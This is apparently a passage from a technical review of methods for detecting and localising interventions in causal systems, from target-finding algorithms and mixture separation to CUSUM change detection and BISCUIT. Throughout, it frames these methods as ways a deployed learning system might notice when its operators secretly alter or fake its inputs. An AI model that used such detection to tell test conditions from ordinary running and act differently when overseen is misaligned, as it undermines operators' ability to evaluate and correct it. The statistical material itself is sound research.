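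An example modelled on one in Yang and colleagues' paper shows how a variable the operators didn't intervene on can get onto the list. Suppose the weather, which no gauge records, affects both the boiler and the radiator, and operators change the noise at the boiler and the pipe. To rule out the radiator, the learner has to condition on the pipe temperature. But the pipe temperature carries information about the boiler, and so about the weather, and the intervention changes how much information it carries. The radiator's conditional distribution therefore changes whichever gauges the learner conditions on, and Jaber and colleagues' algorithm lists all three variables. LIT lists only the boiler and the pipe, because the recovered pipe noise is independent of the radiator given the other two temperatures. LIT's list is shorter because it makes stronger assumptions about how the operators intervene.

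Even LIT cannot always distinguish a target from a hidden variable that affects it. If an unmeasured variable that affects the boiler had changed, and the boiler's own noise had not, LIT could still list the boiler as a target. In some such cases, both explanations give the same dependences, so more tests of dependence won't distinguish them.

Hidden common causes matter more when these algorithms search for input interventions than in most of their other uses, because readings of the same unseen world nearly always share such causes. They affect the search for faked readings in two ways.

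The fake itself causes less trouble than one might expect, because a display, unlike the boiler in the weather example, affects no other variable. Suppose operators replace the displayed pipe temperature with independent draws from N(0,1). JCI can then rule out the boiler and the radiator, if it uses a discovery algorithm that allows hidden common causes. The display's distribution changes under every condition, so it gets the only arrow. (With draws from N(0,2), as in version 3, faithfulness would fail.)

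UT-IGSP, which assumes there are no hidden common causes, does worse on the same data. It gives two graphs the same score of 4. One is the chain A → B → C, with the display and the radiator as targets. The other adds an arrow from A to C and has the display as its only target. A second faked batch would break the tie in favour of the graph with the added arrow, by 5 to 6 (lower is better). The algorithm would then identify the right target but still infer an arrow that doesn't exist.

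The harder problem is that the world also changes when the operators do nothing. JCI, PreDITEr and the algorithm of Jaber and colleagues all assume that hidden variables have the same distributions in every regime. If the weather turns cold between two batches, a learner that relies on this assumption may infer that the operators intervened on several gauges at once.

Yang and colleagues tested this situation on random linear systems of 9 to 15 variables. Half the variables were hidden, and 80% of the hidden ones changed between regimes. LIT and its competitors typically found all the measured targets, so they differed in how many false alarms they raised. LIT raised the fewest, but its score was still well below perfect, partly because some variables were impossible to distinguish from targets.

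This success rests more on experiments than on theory. When there are hidden variables, LIT's guarantee of recovering the noise requires an extra condition. In linear models with non-normal noise, that condition excludes any target with a hidden direct cause. A gauge reading nearly always has such a cause, the quantity it measures. Yang and colleagues found that the recovery also worked when this condition was not met, in tests where the noise was normal within each regime.

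### Accuracy with thousands of samples

The best algorithms make few mistakes when they have plenty of data and there are no hidden common causes. Yang and colleagues generated random systems of 5 to 12 variables, in which about half the variables were targets, with 8 to 32 regimes and 3,000 to 5,000 samples per regime. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported targets that are real with the share of real targets that are reported, and equals 1 when both are 100%.

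In linear systems, CITE and PreDITEr scored almost 1. LIT and UT-IGSP did reasonably well, and JCI did much worse and was too slow to run with more than 8 regimes. In nonlinear systems, PreDITEr's accuracy fell, while LIT, CITE and UT-IGSP performed similarly, with LIT ahead when there were many regimes. LIT also needed fewer than 80 tests on average, against thousands of comparisons for CITE and PreDITEr. However, the benchmark favoured LIT, because all the interventions changed only the noise, as LIT requires, and its implementation was given the number of noise terms that had changed. The type of intervention may have hurt JCI's accuracy, since JCI had done better in earlier studies where interventions shifted the average and not just the variance.

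Squires and colleagues tested UT-IGSP on 100 random linear systems of 20 variables. Each of five interventions shifted the noise of one to four variables by one standard deviation, and the algorithm was given one target of each in advance. With 1,000 to 5,000 samples per intervention, it missed fewer than 0.04 targets on average. Nearly all its errors were false alarms, whereas the exhaustive estimator usually errs by missing targets. The difference arises because UT-IGSP relies on a single conditioning set per variable, taken from its current graph. If that graph is wrong, an untouched variable can appear to have changed, but a real target will still appear changed, assuming faithfulness.

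Evidence from real data is more limited. The usual test is a dataset by Sachs and colleagues (2005), who measured signalling proteins and lipids in human immune cells under various chemical treatments. Squires and colleagues used 1,755 samples as observational data and 4,091 from eight interventions. (The "observational" cells had also received a treatment, but it acted only on receptor enzymes.) UT-IGSP recovered the conventionally accepted network about as well without information about the targets as with it. Brouillard and colleagues report that DCDI performed comparably to other leading methods on the same data. However, comparing results with the accepted network tests only the graph, so it doesn't show how often the algorithms picked the right targets.

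*MetaCaDI* (Ong, Chikahara and Iwata, 2025) reports that there are no well-established real-world benchmarks in which both the true graph and the true targets are known. Researchers therefore mostly use simulations to measure target accuracy.

### Learning to localise from earlier interventions

A deployed system would rarely get thousands of samples of a new intervention, but it might have encountered many earlier interventions in the same environment. Ong and colleagues designed MetaCaDI for this situation. Of the algorithms here, it is the closest to a trained system that has learned to localise interventions.

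**Training phase.** MetaCaDI trains on a collection of datasets from one system with one causal graph. Each dataset comes from a different intervention with unknown targets. In the main experiments there are 20 datasets of 110 samples, and the method splits each into a "support set" of 10 samples, which imitates a small new dataset, and a "query set" of 100. For each dataset, it

1. draws a causal graph from its current beliefs about the graph,
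2. predicts each variable in the support set from its direct causes, using networks for the ordinary mechanisms that all datasets share,
3. fits an alternative mechanism for each variable to the 10 support samples,
4. passes the samples, both sets of predictions and their errors to another network, which outputs a probability that each variable is a target,
5. draws a set of targets from these probabilities and predicts the query set, using the alternative mechanism for the targets and the ordinary one for everything else, and
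6. adjusts the shared networks and its beliefs about the graph to reduce the prediction error.

The adjustment also penalizes the number of arrows and targets, and any dependence between the errors of different variables. This last penalty builds in the assumption that there are no hidden common causes.

Ten samples would normally be far too few to fit a neural network in step 3. MetaCaDI shares all but the last layer of the network across datasets, so the ten samples are needed only to fit the last layer to the new intervention. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) gives that layer's best values in one calculation.

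The networks are trained on prediction error, so they never receive the true targets as labels. If they treat an altered variable as ordinary, they predict it poorly, and if they treat too many variables as altered, they incur the penalty. Ong and colleagues did use the true targets to choose the method's configuration. They tried 100 and kept the one that identified targets best on some of the training datasets.

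In the test phase, MetaCaDI receives a new dataset with as few as 3 samples, possibly from an intervention on variables that were never targets in training. It freezes everything it shares across datasets, including its estimate of the graph, and fits the last layer of the alternative mechanisms to the new samples. It then compares their predictions with those of the ordinary mechanisms and outputs the probability that each variable was a target. It needs no new ordinary data, because the shared networks already contain the ordinary mechanisms.

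Ong and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-target. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All the systems below have 20 variables.

| Test data | MetaCaDI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated genes, 10 samples | 0.74 | earlier methods: about 0.5 |
| Simulated genes, 3 samples | 0.71 | DCDI: 0.60 |
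| Nonlinear, noise levels changed since training | 0.59 | UT-IGSP: 0.65 |
| Nonlinear, mechanisms drifted since training | 0.58 | UT-IGSP: 0.52 |
| Linear with normal noise | 0.53 | UT-IGSP: 0.63 |

MetaCaDI did best on the simulated genes, where each intervention cut the production rate of its target genes to zero. Three samples were enough to rank likely targets clearly better than chance, but the ranking was still far from a reliable way to identify them. Averaged over all thresholds for flagging a gene, fewer than one in ten flagged genes was a true target.

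Subtler interventions needed more data. In artificial nonlinear systems where operators replaced one smooth relation with another, MetaCaDI barely improved on guessing with 3 or 5 samples. With 10 samples its average precision rose to 0.35, compared with about 0.19 for guessing and 0.36 for JCI. On linear systems MetaCaDI was close to chance and UT-IGSP did better, which is unsurprising because MetaCaDI's networks are built for nonlinear relations.

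When Ong and colleagues removed the predictions and their errors from the inputs to step 4, average precision on the nonlinear systems fell from 0.35 to 0.23, close to guessing. MetaCaDI's accuracy therefore depends heavily on predicting each variable from its causes, and only a little on how unusual the raw values look. This fits the previous section's finding that a good model of the ordinary mechanisms makes localisation much easier.

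Like MetaCaDI, a learning system whose operators intervene on its inputs would stay in roughly the same environment, encounter many unlabeled interventions, and have prediction error as a training signal. But its inputs would usually have hidden common causes, which MetaCaDI assumes are absent. MetaCaDI also requires someone to group the samples by intervention before training starts. A system that receives its inputs as one continuous stream would have to infer where each intervention begins and ends.

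## Finding when interventions happened in unsorted data

Most of the data a deployed system receives is unlabelled, whether it arrives as an unordered pool of records or as a stream. A stream is easier in one respect, because neighbouring samples usually come from the same regime.

### Pools with more than one explanation

A pool drawn from several regimes is a mixture, and each regime is one of its components. Kumar and Sinha (2021), in *Disentangling Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions*, show that a learner may be unable to recover the components even if it knows exactly how the system ordinarily behaves. Their example has a single variable with two values. Suppose this is a pump in the heating plant that ordinarily runs half the time, and the pool shows it running in 60% of records. Many explanations fit, including these:

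| Forced on | Forced off | Left alone | Running overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 20% + 40% = 60% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% + 30% = 60% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% + 0% = 60% |

More records wouldn't help, because forcing the pump on and off equally often looks just like ordinary running.

Kumar and Sinha prove that the answer becomes unique under two conditions:

- **Exclusion:** for each variable, there is at least one value that the operators never force.
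- **Positivity:** every combination of values has some chance of occurring in ordinary data.

For the pump, exclusion means that operators either never force it on or never force it off, which leaves only the first row of the table. The learner doesn't have to know in advance which value they avoid. Positivity matters because if the pump ordinarily never ran, forcing it off would change nothing, so the learner couldn't tell in what share of the records operators had done so.

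Under these conditions the learner recovers each component's targets, which are the variables that operators fixed, and the values they chose. However, it must be given the causal graph and the ordinary distribution, and the result covers only interventions that set variables to fixed values. Operators satisfy exclusion if they always replace a reading with the same constant, but not if they draw replacements at random from the gauge's whole range, as in the plant examples.

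The method also needs a lot of data. It adds variables one at a time in causal order, so early errors carry over into later steps. In Kumar and Sinha's simulations with about a million samples, the share of interventions it identified fell quickly as the systems grew from 4 to 32 variables.

### Separating interventions in linear systems

In *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions*, Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler (2024) separate pooled data by intervention without knowing the causal graph or how the data are distributed when no one intervenes. But their method assumes linear mechanisms, Gaussian noise, no hidden common causes, and interventions that each target a single variable.

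In such a system, every reading is a weighted sum of normal noise terms, so the readings in any one regime jointly follow a normal distribution. An intervention changes some of the weights or the noise of its target, but the readings are still weighted sums of normal terms. Each regime adds one normal distribution to the pool, with its own averages and covariances. Statisticians have methods for separating mixtures of normal distributions, provided no two of them are identical.

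Kumar and colleagues guarantee this with a condition they call "effective intervention". Each intervention must do at least one of the following to its target:

- shift the average of its noise,
- change the variance of its noise, or
- change the weights on its direct causes.

This is a weak condition, since an intervention that did none of these would leave the data unchanged. The main step of the proof shows that any two components then differ in their averages or covariances, by an amount that grows with the size of the changes. For a fixed number of components, the number of samples the learner needs grows polynomially with the number of variables, the desired accuracy, and the inverse of the size of the changes.

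Suppose a tenth of the plant's records come from version 1, in which operators set the real pipe temperature to draws from N(0,2) and every gauge keeps its usual distribution. The pipe reading minus the boiler reading follows N(0,1) in ordinary records and N(0,3) in altered ones. In the pool, about 0.67% of these differences lie more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a normal variable. A learner that knows the noise is normal can therefore tell that the pool contains more than one regime, even if it has never seen ordinary records on their own. Without that knowledge, it could attribute the extreme values to the plant's own noise.

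Recovering the components still doesn't reveal which records the operators altered. A record from version 1 supplies 0.65 nats of evidence on average, which typically multiplies the odds of an intervention by about 1.9. If operators altered a tenth of the records, the odds start at 9 to 1 against and end at about 5 to 1 against. The learner could know quite precisely what fraction of its records the operators altered, and how, without being able to identify most of the altered records.

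Separating the components also doesn't identify the intervention targets. To find them, Kumar and colleagues pass the components, along with a separate set of observational samples, to UT-IGSP, the ordering search by Squires and colleagues. Without those samples, the method provides no way to tell which component is ordinary running. A learner whose operators intervene rarely could guess that it is the largest one. In version 1, that guess would not be enough to find the targets. The components are separable, but version 1 violates a faithfulness assumption that UT-IGSP needs.

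The theorem relies on a separation algorithm that serves more to prove separation is possible than to do it in practice. For their simulations, Kumar and colleagues instead used expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between assigning records to components and re-estimating the components. They pooled equal shares of ordinary and interventional data from systems of 4, 6 and 8 variables, with about 1,000 to 131,000 samples in total. The procedure found the right number of components even in small samples. Its estimates of the components improved with more data, though larger systems needed more samples. To measure how much accuracy was lost through mixing, the researchers also ran UT-IGSP on the true components. This identified the intervention targets much more accurately with up to about 16,000 samples but made little difference beyond that.

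The results on real data were much weaker. Kumar and colleagues pooled 5,846 measurements, taken under one observational condition and five interventions, from the immune-cell dataset of Sachs and colleagues. With the setting used in their simulations, the method found two components instead of six, and the best setting they tried found four. They scored the estimated targets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of variables in both the estimated and true target sets divided by the number in either, so a perfect score is 1. The method averaged 0.03. UT-IGSP scored only 0.05 even with correctly sorted data, so mixing was not the main obstacle, and UT-IGSP's accuracy in simulations is a poor guide to how well it identifies targets in real cells.

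### Dividing a time series into regimes

When data arrive in order, an intervention that lasts leaves an unbroken stretch of altered samples. A learner that ignores this can form a misleading picture of the system. *Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) took a method that assumes one unchanging causal graph and applied it to data from systems that switched between graphs. The method recovered approximately the union of the graphs, which contains every arrow present in any regime. A hard intervention would leave no trace in such a union, because it only removes arrows, and the union still includes them from the ordinary regime.

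Finding the regimes involves a circular problem. The learner needs the regimes to fit the mechanisms, and it needs the mechanisms to recognise the regimes. Recent methods get around this by alternating between the two. Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues (2025), in *SPACETIME*, start from a graph with no arrows and repeat three steps:

1. Fit a model of each variable, given its direct causes, to a short stretch of data after the last known changepoint. Use these models to predict the other data, and mark the next changepoint where the prediction errors change.
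2. Test which of the resulting segments have the same mechanisms, and group those together, so that a regime can recur.
3. Search for the graph that, given these regimes, allows the shortest combined description of the mechanisms and the data.

The procedure usually settles within three rounds.

An intervention like version 1 can be detected from prediction errors but not from each gauge's raw readings, whose distribution stays the same. If it began partway through a series, the first round would miss it, because the graph has no arrows yet and the learner can only check each gauge on its own. Once the graph has an arrow from the boiler to the pipe, the variance of the pipe's prediction error jumps from 1 to 3 when the intervention starts. A learner with the arrow backwards would predict the boiler from the pipe, and the variance of the boiler's prediction error would rise from 0.5 to 1.5.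 So a learner with a wrong arrow can still notice when the change happened, although it may blame the wrong gauge.

Mameche and colleagues' simulations support this. On small systems with 200 time points, three regimes and two changepoints, SpaceTime found the changepoints nearly as well with its own estimated graph as with the true one. The method assumes no hidden common causes, that the graph's arrows stay the same in every regime, and that each regime lasts a minimum time, set to 30 time points in most of the experiments. It could therefore miss an intervention that lasted only a few samples.

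They also applied SpaceTime to several years of measurements of heat, radiation and carbon exchange in various ecosystems. At two sites, most years from 2000 to 2009 shared the same mechanisms, but the method picked out abnormal periods, which the researchers link to events such as the European drought of 2003. No operator caused that drought, so a learner that used the same method on its own inputs would still have to distinguish its operators' interventions from other changes in those inputs.

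*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) allows each regime to have a different graph, which suits hard interventions better. Its algorithm, RCBNB-MB, first assigns time points to regimes at random. It then fits a graph and a set of predictors to each regime, and reassigns every time point to the regime whose predictors give the smallest total squared error. It repeats this from many random starts and keeps the best result.

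The algorithm predicts each variable from its Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Zan and colleagues chose this set because it makes the predictions less sensitive to errors in the graph. It can also help detect interventions that change only the noise. If operators loosen a valve and double the variance of the noise at the pipe, the best prediction of each gauge from its direct causes stays the same, but the best prediction of the pipe from both its neighbours changes. Before the intervention, that prediction weights the boiler and the radiator equally. Afterwards, it gives the radiator twice as much weight as the boiler.

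In simulations with six variables and 600 time points, RCBNB-MB put 1.27% of time points (about 8) in the wrong regime when there were two regimes, and 0.81% when there were three. Its graphs were less accurate, with F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.66. Another method misassigned 0.24% and 0.39% of time points, but its graphs scored 0.57 and 0.54. This is further evidence that a learner can detect when a system changed without learning its structure very accurately.

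However, these changes were large. The graphs of any two regimes shared at most seven arrows, whereas an input intervention may alter only one reading. RCBNB-MB adds up the errors of all the variables, so the evidence from one altered reading would have to be detectable among the ordinary errors of all the others.

Zan and colleagues also tested the algorithm on eight measurements taken every minute from an IT monitoring system. An expert had identified a 100-minute anomaly in the 2,100-minute series. With the number of regimes set to two, the algorithm recovered the normal and abnormal periods well. When the number was set to three, it added a regime at the boundary between them. The prediction error fell from 3.56 to 3.02 even though the expert recognised only two regimes, so a lower error is not enough to determine the number of regimes. The user has to supply this number, along with a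 minimum size for each regime and a limit on how often regimes may switch. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to converge to the right answer.

### Raising an alarm as the data arrive

Regime-finding methods analyze a series after it is complete. To detect an intervention while it is under way, a learner has to decide after each sample whether it has enough evidence. Statisticians call this sequential or quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to industrial quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts tested each measurement separately, which is simple but slow to reveal small changes. E. S. Page proposed combining the evidence from current and past measurements.

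Page's procedure is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Let p be the probability density of a sample under the intervention and q its density in ordinary running. The learner keeps a running sum W, which starts at zero, and updates it with each sample:

W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ln(p(x_n)/q(x_n)))

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. In version 1 only the pipe's mechanism changes, so the log-likelihood ratio depends only on the boiler reading a and the pipe reading b:

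ln(p/q) = ½(b − a)² − ¼b² − ½ ln 2

If the boiler reads 1.0, a pipe reading of 1.4 lowers the sum by 0.76 nats, but never below zero. A pipe reading of −1.6 raises it by 2.39 nats.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the average step is negative before a change and positive after it. In the plant, the steps average −0.35 nats in ordinary running and +0.65 under version 1. Without the reset at zero, a thousand ordinary samples would leave the sum near −350, and the learner would need more than 500 altered samples to bring it back to zero.

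The threshold controls false alarms. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that setting h to ln γ ensures a mean time between false alarms of at least γ samples. The average delay after a change is then roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D(P‖Q)

where D(P‖Q) is the KL divergence of the intervention regime from ordinary running. The reason is simple, as Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains: the alarm requires ln γ nats of evidence, and each sample supplies D(P‖Q) nats on average. CUSUM is also the best possible rule by a standard worst-case measure. For any given limit on false alarms, *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes, it has the shortest worst-case average delay.

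Suppose we allow one false alarm per 1,000 samples. The threshold is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, so the delays are

- version 1 (operators heat or cool the real pipe): 6.91 / 0.65 ≈ 11 samples
- version 2 (the same, with a narrower range of temperatures): 6.91 / 0.50 ≈ 14 samples
- version 3 (operators replace only the displayed pipe temperature): 6.91 / 2.31 ≈ 3 samples

Reducing false alarms to one per million samples requires 13.8 nats, which only doubles the delays, to about 21, 28 and 6 samples.

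The formula is asymptotic, so its relative error vanishes only as false alarms become extremely rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe one source of error, called overshoot. The sum moves in jumps, so it usually lands somewhat above the threshold, not exactly on it. In version 3 the average jump is a third of the threshold, so "about 3 samples" is only a rough guide.

Faint changes take much longer to detect. If operators shift a single reading by a tenth of its standard deviation, and the learner has nothing to compare it with, each sample supplies only 0.005 nats, so reaching the same threshold takes about 1,400 samples. When the divergence is zero, the learner cannot detect the change from any number of samples.

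### Why a replaced reading is easier to notice

The delay is shorter for a faked display because the false reading conflicts with both the boiler and the radiator. A real change to the pipe conflicts only with the boiler, since the radiator responds as usual.

The difference grows with the number of gauges. Suppose the plant had a second radiator gauge that responded to the pipe just as the first does. The evidence for a faked display would rise from 2.31 to 4.10 nats per sample, and the delay would fall below 2 samples. The evidence for version 1 would stay at 0.65 nats however many radiator gauges we added, because they would all match the pipe. A system that receives many overlapping readings of one world can therefore more easily detect a careless replacement of any one of them.

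These delays apply when the learner knows what the intervention looks like. If it watches for version 1 while operators are faking the display, it still notices, but it gains only 0.65 nats per sample and needs 11 samples instead of 3. The reverse mistake is worse. If it watches for a faked display while operators are changing the real pipe, its sum tends to fall by 0.19 nats per sample, and an alarm comes only by chance.

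A learner can keep a separate sum for each intervention it suspects. With K sums, raising the threshold by ln K keeps the false alarm rate within the same limit. The increase is 0.69 nats for two interventions, or about one extra sample for version 1, and 3 nats for 20 possible targets. The first sum to reach the threshold is also evidence of which intervention took place, so it helps with localisation.

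### A detector that learned its own evidence

A trained system would normally have to learn the log-likelihood ratio from examples. Itkin studied a detector that learns this way to find hallucinations, which are passages in a language model's output that its source material does not support. Finding where a hallucination starts is a change detection problem, like finding where an intervention starts. The detector is a recurrent neural network that reads 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word) and carries a summary forward from one token to the next. Itkin argues that such a network, when it learns to label each token, behaves like CUSUM with a learned log-likelihood ratio.

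The measurements appeared to supply about 3.5 nats per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, this gives a theoretical minimum delay of 4.61 / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The network took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the hallucinations it caught, and it caught fewer than a third of them. When Itkin included the missed ones, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Itkin attributes most of the gap to the quality of the learned evidence. For any score a detector accumulates, the delay is roughly ln γ divided by the rate at which the score yields usable evidence. That rate can equal the KL divergence only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio, up to a constant and a change of scale. The network's score achieved about 1/4.5 of the available rate, and recalibrating it did not help. Another factor of about two arose because the formula is asymptotic. The theoretical minimum is uncertain, since the 3.5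 nats figure treats the measurements as independent normal variables, and Itkin found that a CUSUM built on the same simplification took 41 tokens. Still, the example suggests that a trained detector can be many times slower than the formula implies.

### Interventions that do not last

CUSUM adds up evidence from successive samples, so it relies on the intervention continuing. If operators change the real pipe temperature for only five samples, they leave about 3.3 nats of evidence on average, less than half the threshold. If they alter isolated episodes, each one has to provide enough evidence by itself to be detected, because the ordinary episodes in between pull the sum back towards zero.

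The right tool for isolated interventions is a version of Shewhart's chart that compares each sample's log-likelihood ratio with a threshold and ignores earlier samples. Xie and colleagues point out that, for a given false alarm rate, this rule gives the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. In the plant, with one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary samples, the rule would catch only about 8% of single samples from version 1 and 23% of those from version 3. If operators faked the display in one episode out of 1,000, about four out of five alarms would be false.

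A learner with a long memory can still learn from scattered interventions, because its data are a mixture of normal and altered episodes. It can estimate how common the interventions are and what the replacements look like, which improves its log-likelihood ratio for the next episode. But more experience cannot raise the 8% and 23% rates, which are already those of a learner that knows both distributions exactly. Raising them takes more evidence within each episode. For example, a second radiator gauge would raise the chance of catching a faked display from 23% to about 34%.

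## Finding targets when the variables must be learned too

The algorithms described so far work on named variables, such as the readings of three gauges. A system that learns from a camera or text instead receives pixels or tokens, which make poor variables. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that intervening on a single pixel is generally not meaningful, and that the effect of disabling a gene doesn't show up in any one pixel of a microscope image. The gene affects hidden features of the cell, which a learner has to infer from the whole image. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover such hidden variables from raw data, usually together with the causal graph that connects them.

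### Why the hidden variables are ambiguous

Suppose a thermal camera films two unconnected boilers, whose temperatures H1 and H2 are independent draws from N(0,1). Each pixel picks up heat from both, so its brightness is a weighted sum of H1 and H2. Now define two other quantities:

- U = (H1 + H2)/√2
- V = (H2 − H1)/√2

This is a 45-degree rotation of the original pair. U and V are also independent and follow N(0,1), because rotating the joint distribution of two independent standard normal variables leaves it unchanged. A pixel's brightness of 3 × H1 + H2 can also be written as 2.83 × U − 1.41 × V. The two descriptions give every image the same probability, so we can't tell from any number of images which one matches the real boilers. Every other angle works too, so there are infinitely many such descriptions.

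This ambiguity affects localisation but not detection. If operators raise the first boiler's temperature by 1, each image supplies 0.5 nats of evidence whether the learner uses H1 and H2 or U and V. With H1 and H2, all of that evidence is for a change in one variable, but with U and V it is split evenly between the two, so the learner reports two targets.

Moran and Aragam explain that a learner can resolve the ambiguity if it restricts the model or has data from several regimes. For example, it could assume that each boiler has at least two pixels that respond to it alone, or that the temperatures are independent and not normally distributed, since rotating such variables changes their joint distribution. These restrictions are enough when pixels are weighted sums of the temperatures. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric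 Mixing* that if the camera may distort the temperatures in any nonlinear way, even independent hidden variables can't be recovered without further assumptions.

Data from several regimes help because interventions can look different across them. Ni adds the condition that the model must restrict which parts of the mechanisms, and of the map from hidden variables to measurements, may change between regimes.

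### A switch for each hidden variable

BISCUIT, a method by Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, learns hidden variables and intervention targets together from a sequence of images. It assumes that each hidden variable has exactly two mechanisms, one ordinary and one altered, and an unknown on/off switch that selects between them. The switch depends on the previous state of the scene and on a regime signal that the learner observes, such as the position of a robot's arm:

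switch_i(t) = f_i(signal(t), state(t−1))

p(state(t) | state(t−1), signal(t)) = product over i of p_i(variable_i(t) | state(t−1), switch_i(t))

The previous state matters because, for instance, whether an arm hits a cube depends on where the cube was. DCDI has similar switches, but it needs named variables and keeps each switch fixed for a whole regime, whereas BISCUIT's switches can change at every time step.

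The core of BISCUIT is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. For each pair of consecutive images,

1. the encoder turns both images into values of the hidden variables,
2. a small network for each variable predicts its switch from the signal and the previous values,
3. another small network predicts the variable's new value, as a mean and a spread, from its switch and the previous values, and
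4. the decoder rebuilds the new image from the encoder's values.

Training reduces the decoder's error plus the KL divergence between the encoder's values and the predicted ones. The learner never receives the true variables or switches, and it doesn't need to know how many variables there are, since it can start with too many and leave some unused. Lippe and colleagues found that strictly binary switches trained poorly, so each switch starts as a continuous value and gradually becomes closer to binary. For complicated images, they train the autoencoder first, then a second, invertible network that turns the autoencoder's output into causal variables.

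### Two means against three

The restriction to two mechanisms is what rules out rotations. Suppose a robot can act on either boiler, and that acting on one raises its mean temperature from 0 to 1. The means in each case are

| Robot acts on | H1 | H2 | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither boiler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first boiler | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| second boiler | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

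An on/off switch can describe a variable with two possible means, such as H1 or H2, but not U or V, which each have three. Most other rotation angles give each variable four possible means. Only rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees leave two, and those just swap the boilers or reverse the sign of a temperature.

The argument fails if the robot always acts on both boilers or neither. Then only the top and bottom rows of the table occur, so U has two means and V has one, and the wrong description fits as well as the right one. Lippe and colleagues therefore require every variable to have a distinct interaction pattern. Whatever the previous state, no variable's switch may be a function of another's. This rules out two switches that always agree or always disagree, and a switch that never changes.

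Their theorem needs one more condition, because with many variables and few actions some wrong descriptions can still fit. Either the intervention must change more than a variable's mean (its spread, for example), or the size of the effect must depend on the previous state, in a different way for each variable. A robot that always added one degree would not meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that each image determines all the hidden variables, and that these affect one another only from one time step to the next.

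### How many actions are enough

Meeting the distinct-pattern condition takes few actions. If the switches do not depend on the previous state, ⌊log2 K⌋ + 2 different actions are enough for K variables, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Each variable's switch settings under n actions form a string of n zeros and ones, and there are 2^n such strings. Two of them are constant and can't be used. The rest form pairs of opposites, and only one string from each pair can be used. That leaves 2^(n−1) − 1 usable strings, so 4 actions can separate up to 7 variables and 5 can separate up to 15.

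Three actions would meet the condition for the heating plant's three temperatures: do nothing, act on the boiler and the radiator, and act on the pipe and the radiator. A million variables would need only 21 actions, whereas earlier methods with a similar set-up needed a number of regimes proportional to the number of variables. But if the switches depend on the previous state, as in a collision, the learner may need many more actions, in the worst case different ones for every state.

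### Accuracy in simulated scenes

Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT in three simulated environments:

- **Coloured tiles.** A robotic arm moves over a pattern of tiles, and touching a tile changes one hidden variable. The tiles' colours are a scrambled mixture of all the variables. The signal is the arm's position.
- **A robot hand and a cube.** A finger that touches the cube changes the colour of its own tip and may move the cube. The signal consists of the angles of the robot's motors, now and one step earlier.
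- **A kitchen.** An agent moves a plate and an egg and operates appliances. The signal is the position of a pixel on the object it acts on.

In the table below, "match" is the share of a true variable's variation that its learned counterpart explains, and "leakage" is the largest share that any other learned variable explains. The last column gives the F1 score of the learned switches against the true interactions.

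| Environment | Variables | Match | Leakage | Targets (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured tiles | 6 or 9 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.98 |
| Robot hand and cube | 7 | 0.97 | 0.01 | fingertips 0.45–0.50; cube 0.72; friction settings 0.93–0.97 |
| Kitchen | 18 | 0.96 | 0.15 | not reported |

On the tiles, accuracy stayed the same when the researchers cut the number of actions to the theoretical minimum of 4 or 5. Three earlier methods that received the same signal did much worse everywhere, with matches between 0.28 and 0.67.

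The fingertip scores are better than they look. Collisions occur in only about 5% of frames, so a detector that flagged every frame would score about 0.1. Most errors came from switches that turned on a frame too early. Still, accurate variables don't guarantee accurate targets, since BISCUIT recovered the fingertips' colours almost perfectly but often got the time of the touch wrong.

In the kitchen, BISCUIT failed to separate the plate from the egg and gave them one shared switch. Their positions are strongly correlated because they can't occupy the same place and the agent can hold only one at a time. For the other objects, the learned switches turned on in the right regions of the image, and some of these regions moved when the scene changed.

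### A test on real images

These methods may perform better in simulations than on real systems. For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarisers between them. The hidden variables were the five control settings, which the researchers knew. They tested three methods, though not BISCUIT, and none consistently recovered the settings.

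One of the three was CITRIS, an earlier method by Lippe and colleagues that receives the true intervention targets at every step. Its match score was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones. Another method, which must infer the targets from sorted batches, had an average correlation with the true settings of 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. Gamella and colleagues suggest that this method depends on detecting interventions among the hidden variables, and that noise in the camera and the light may have left it with too little statistical power. An ordinary network trained on labelled examples recovered the settings reliably, so the images did contain the necessary information.

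### When nobody announces the intervention

BISCUIT's results depend on the regime signal. For the robot, this signal is the position of its arm, so the system learns the effects of known actions. A system whose operators intervene without notice has no such signal. If the previous state doesn't predict when they act either, BISCUIT has nothing to compute the switches from.

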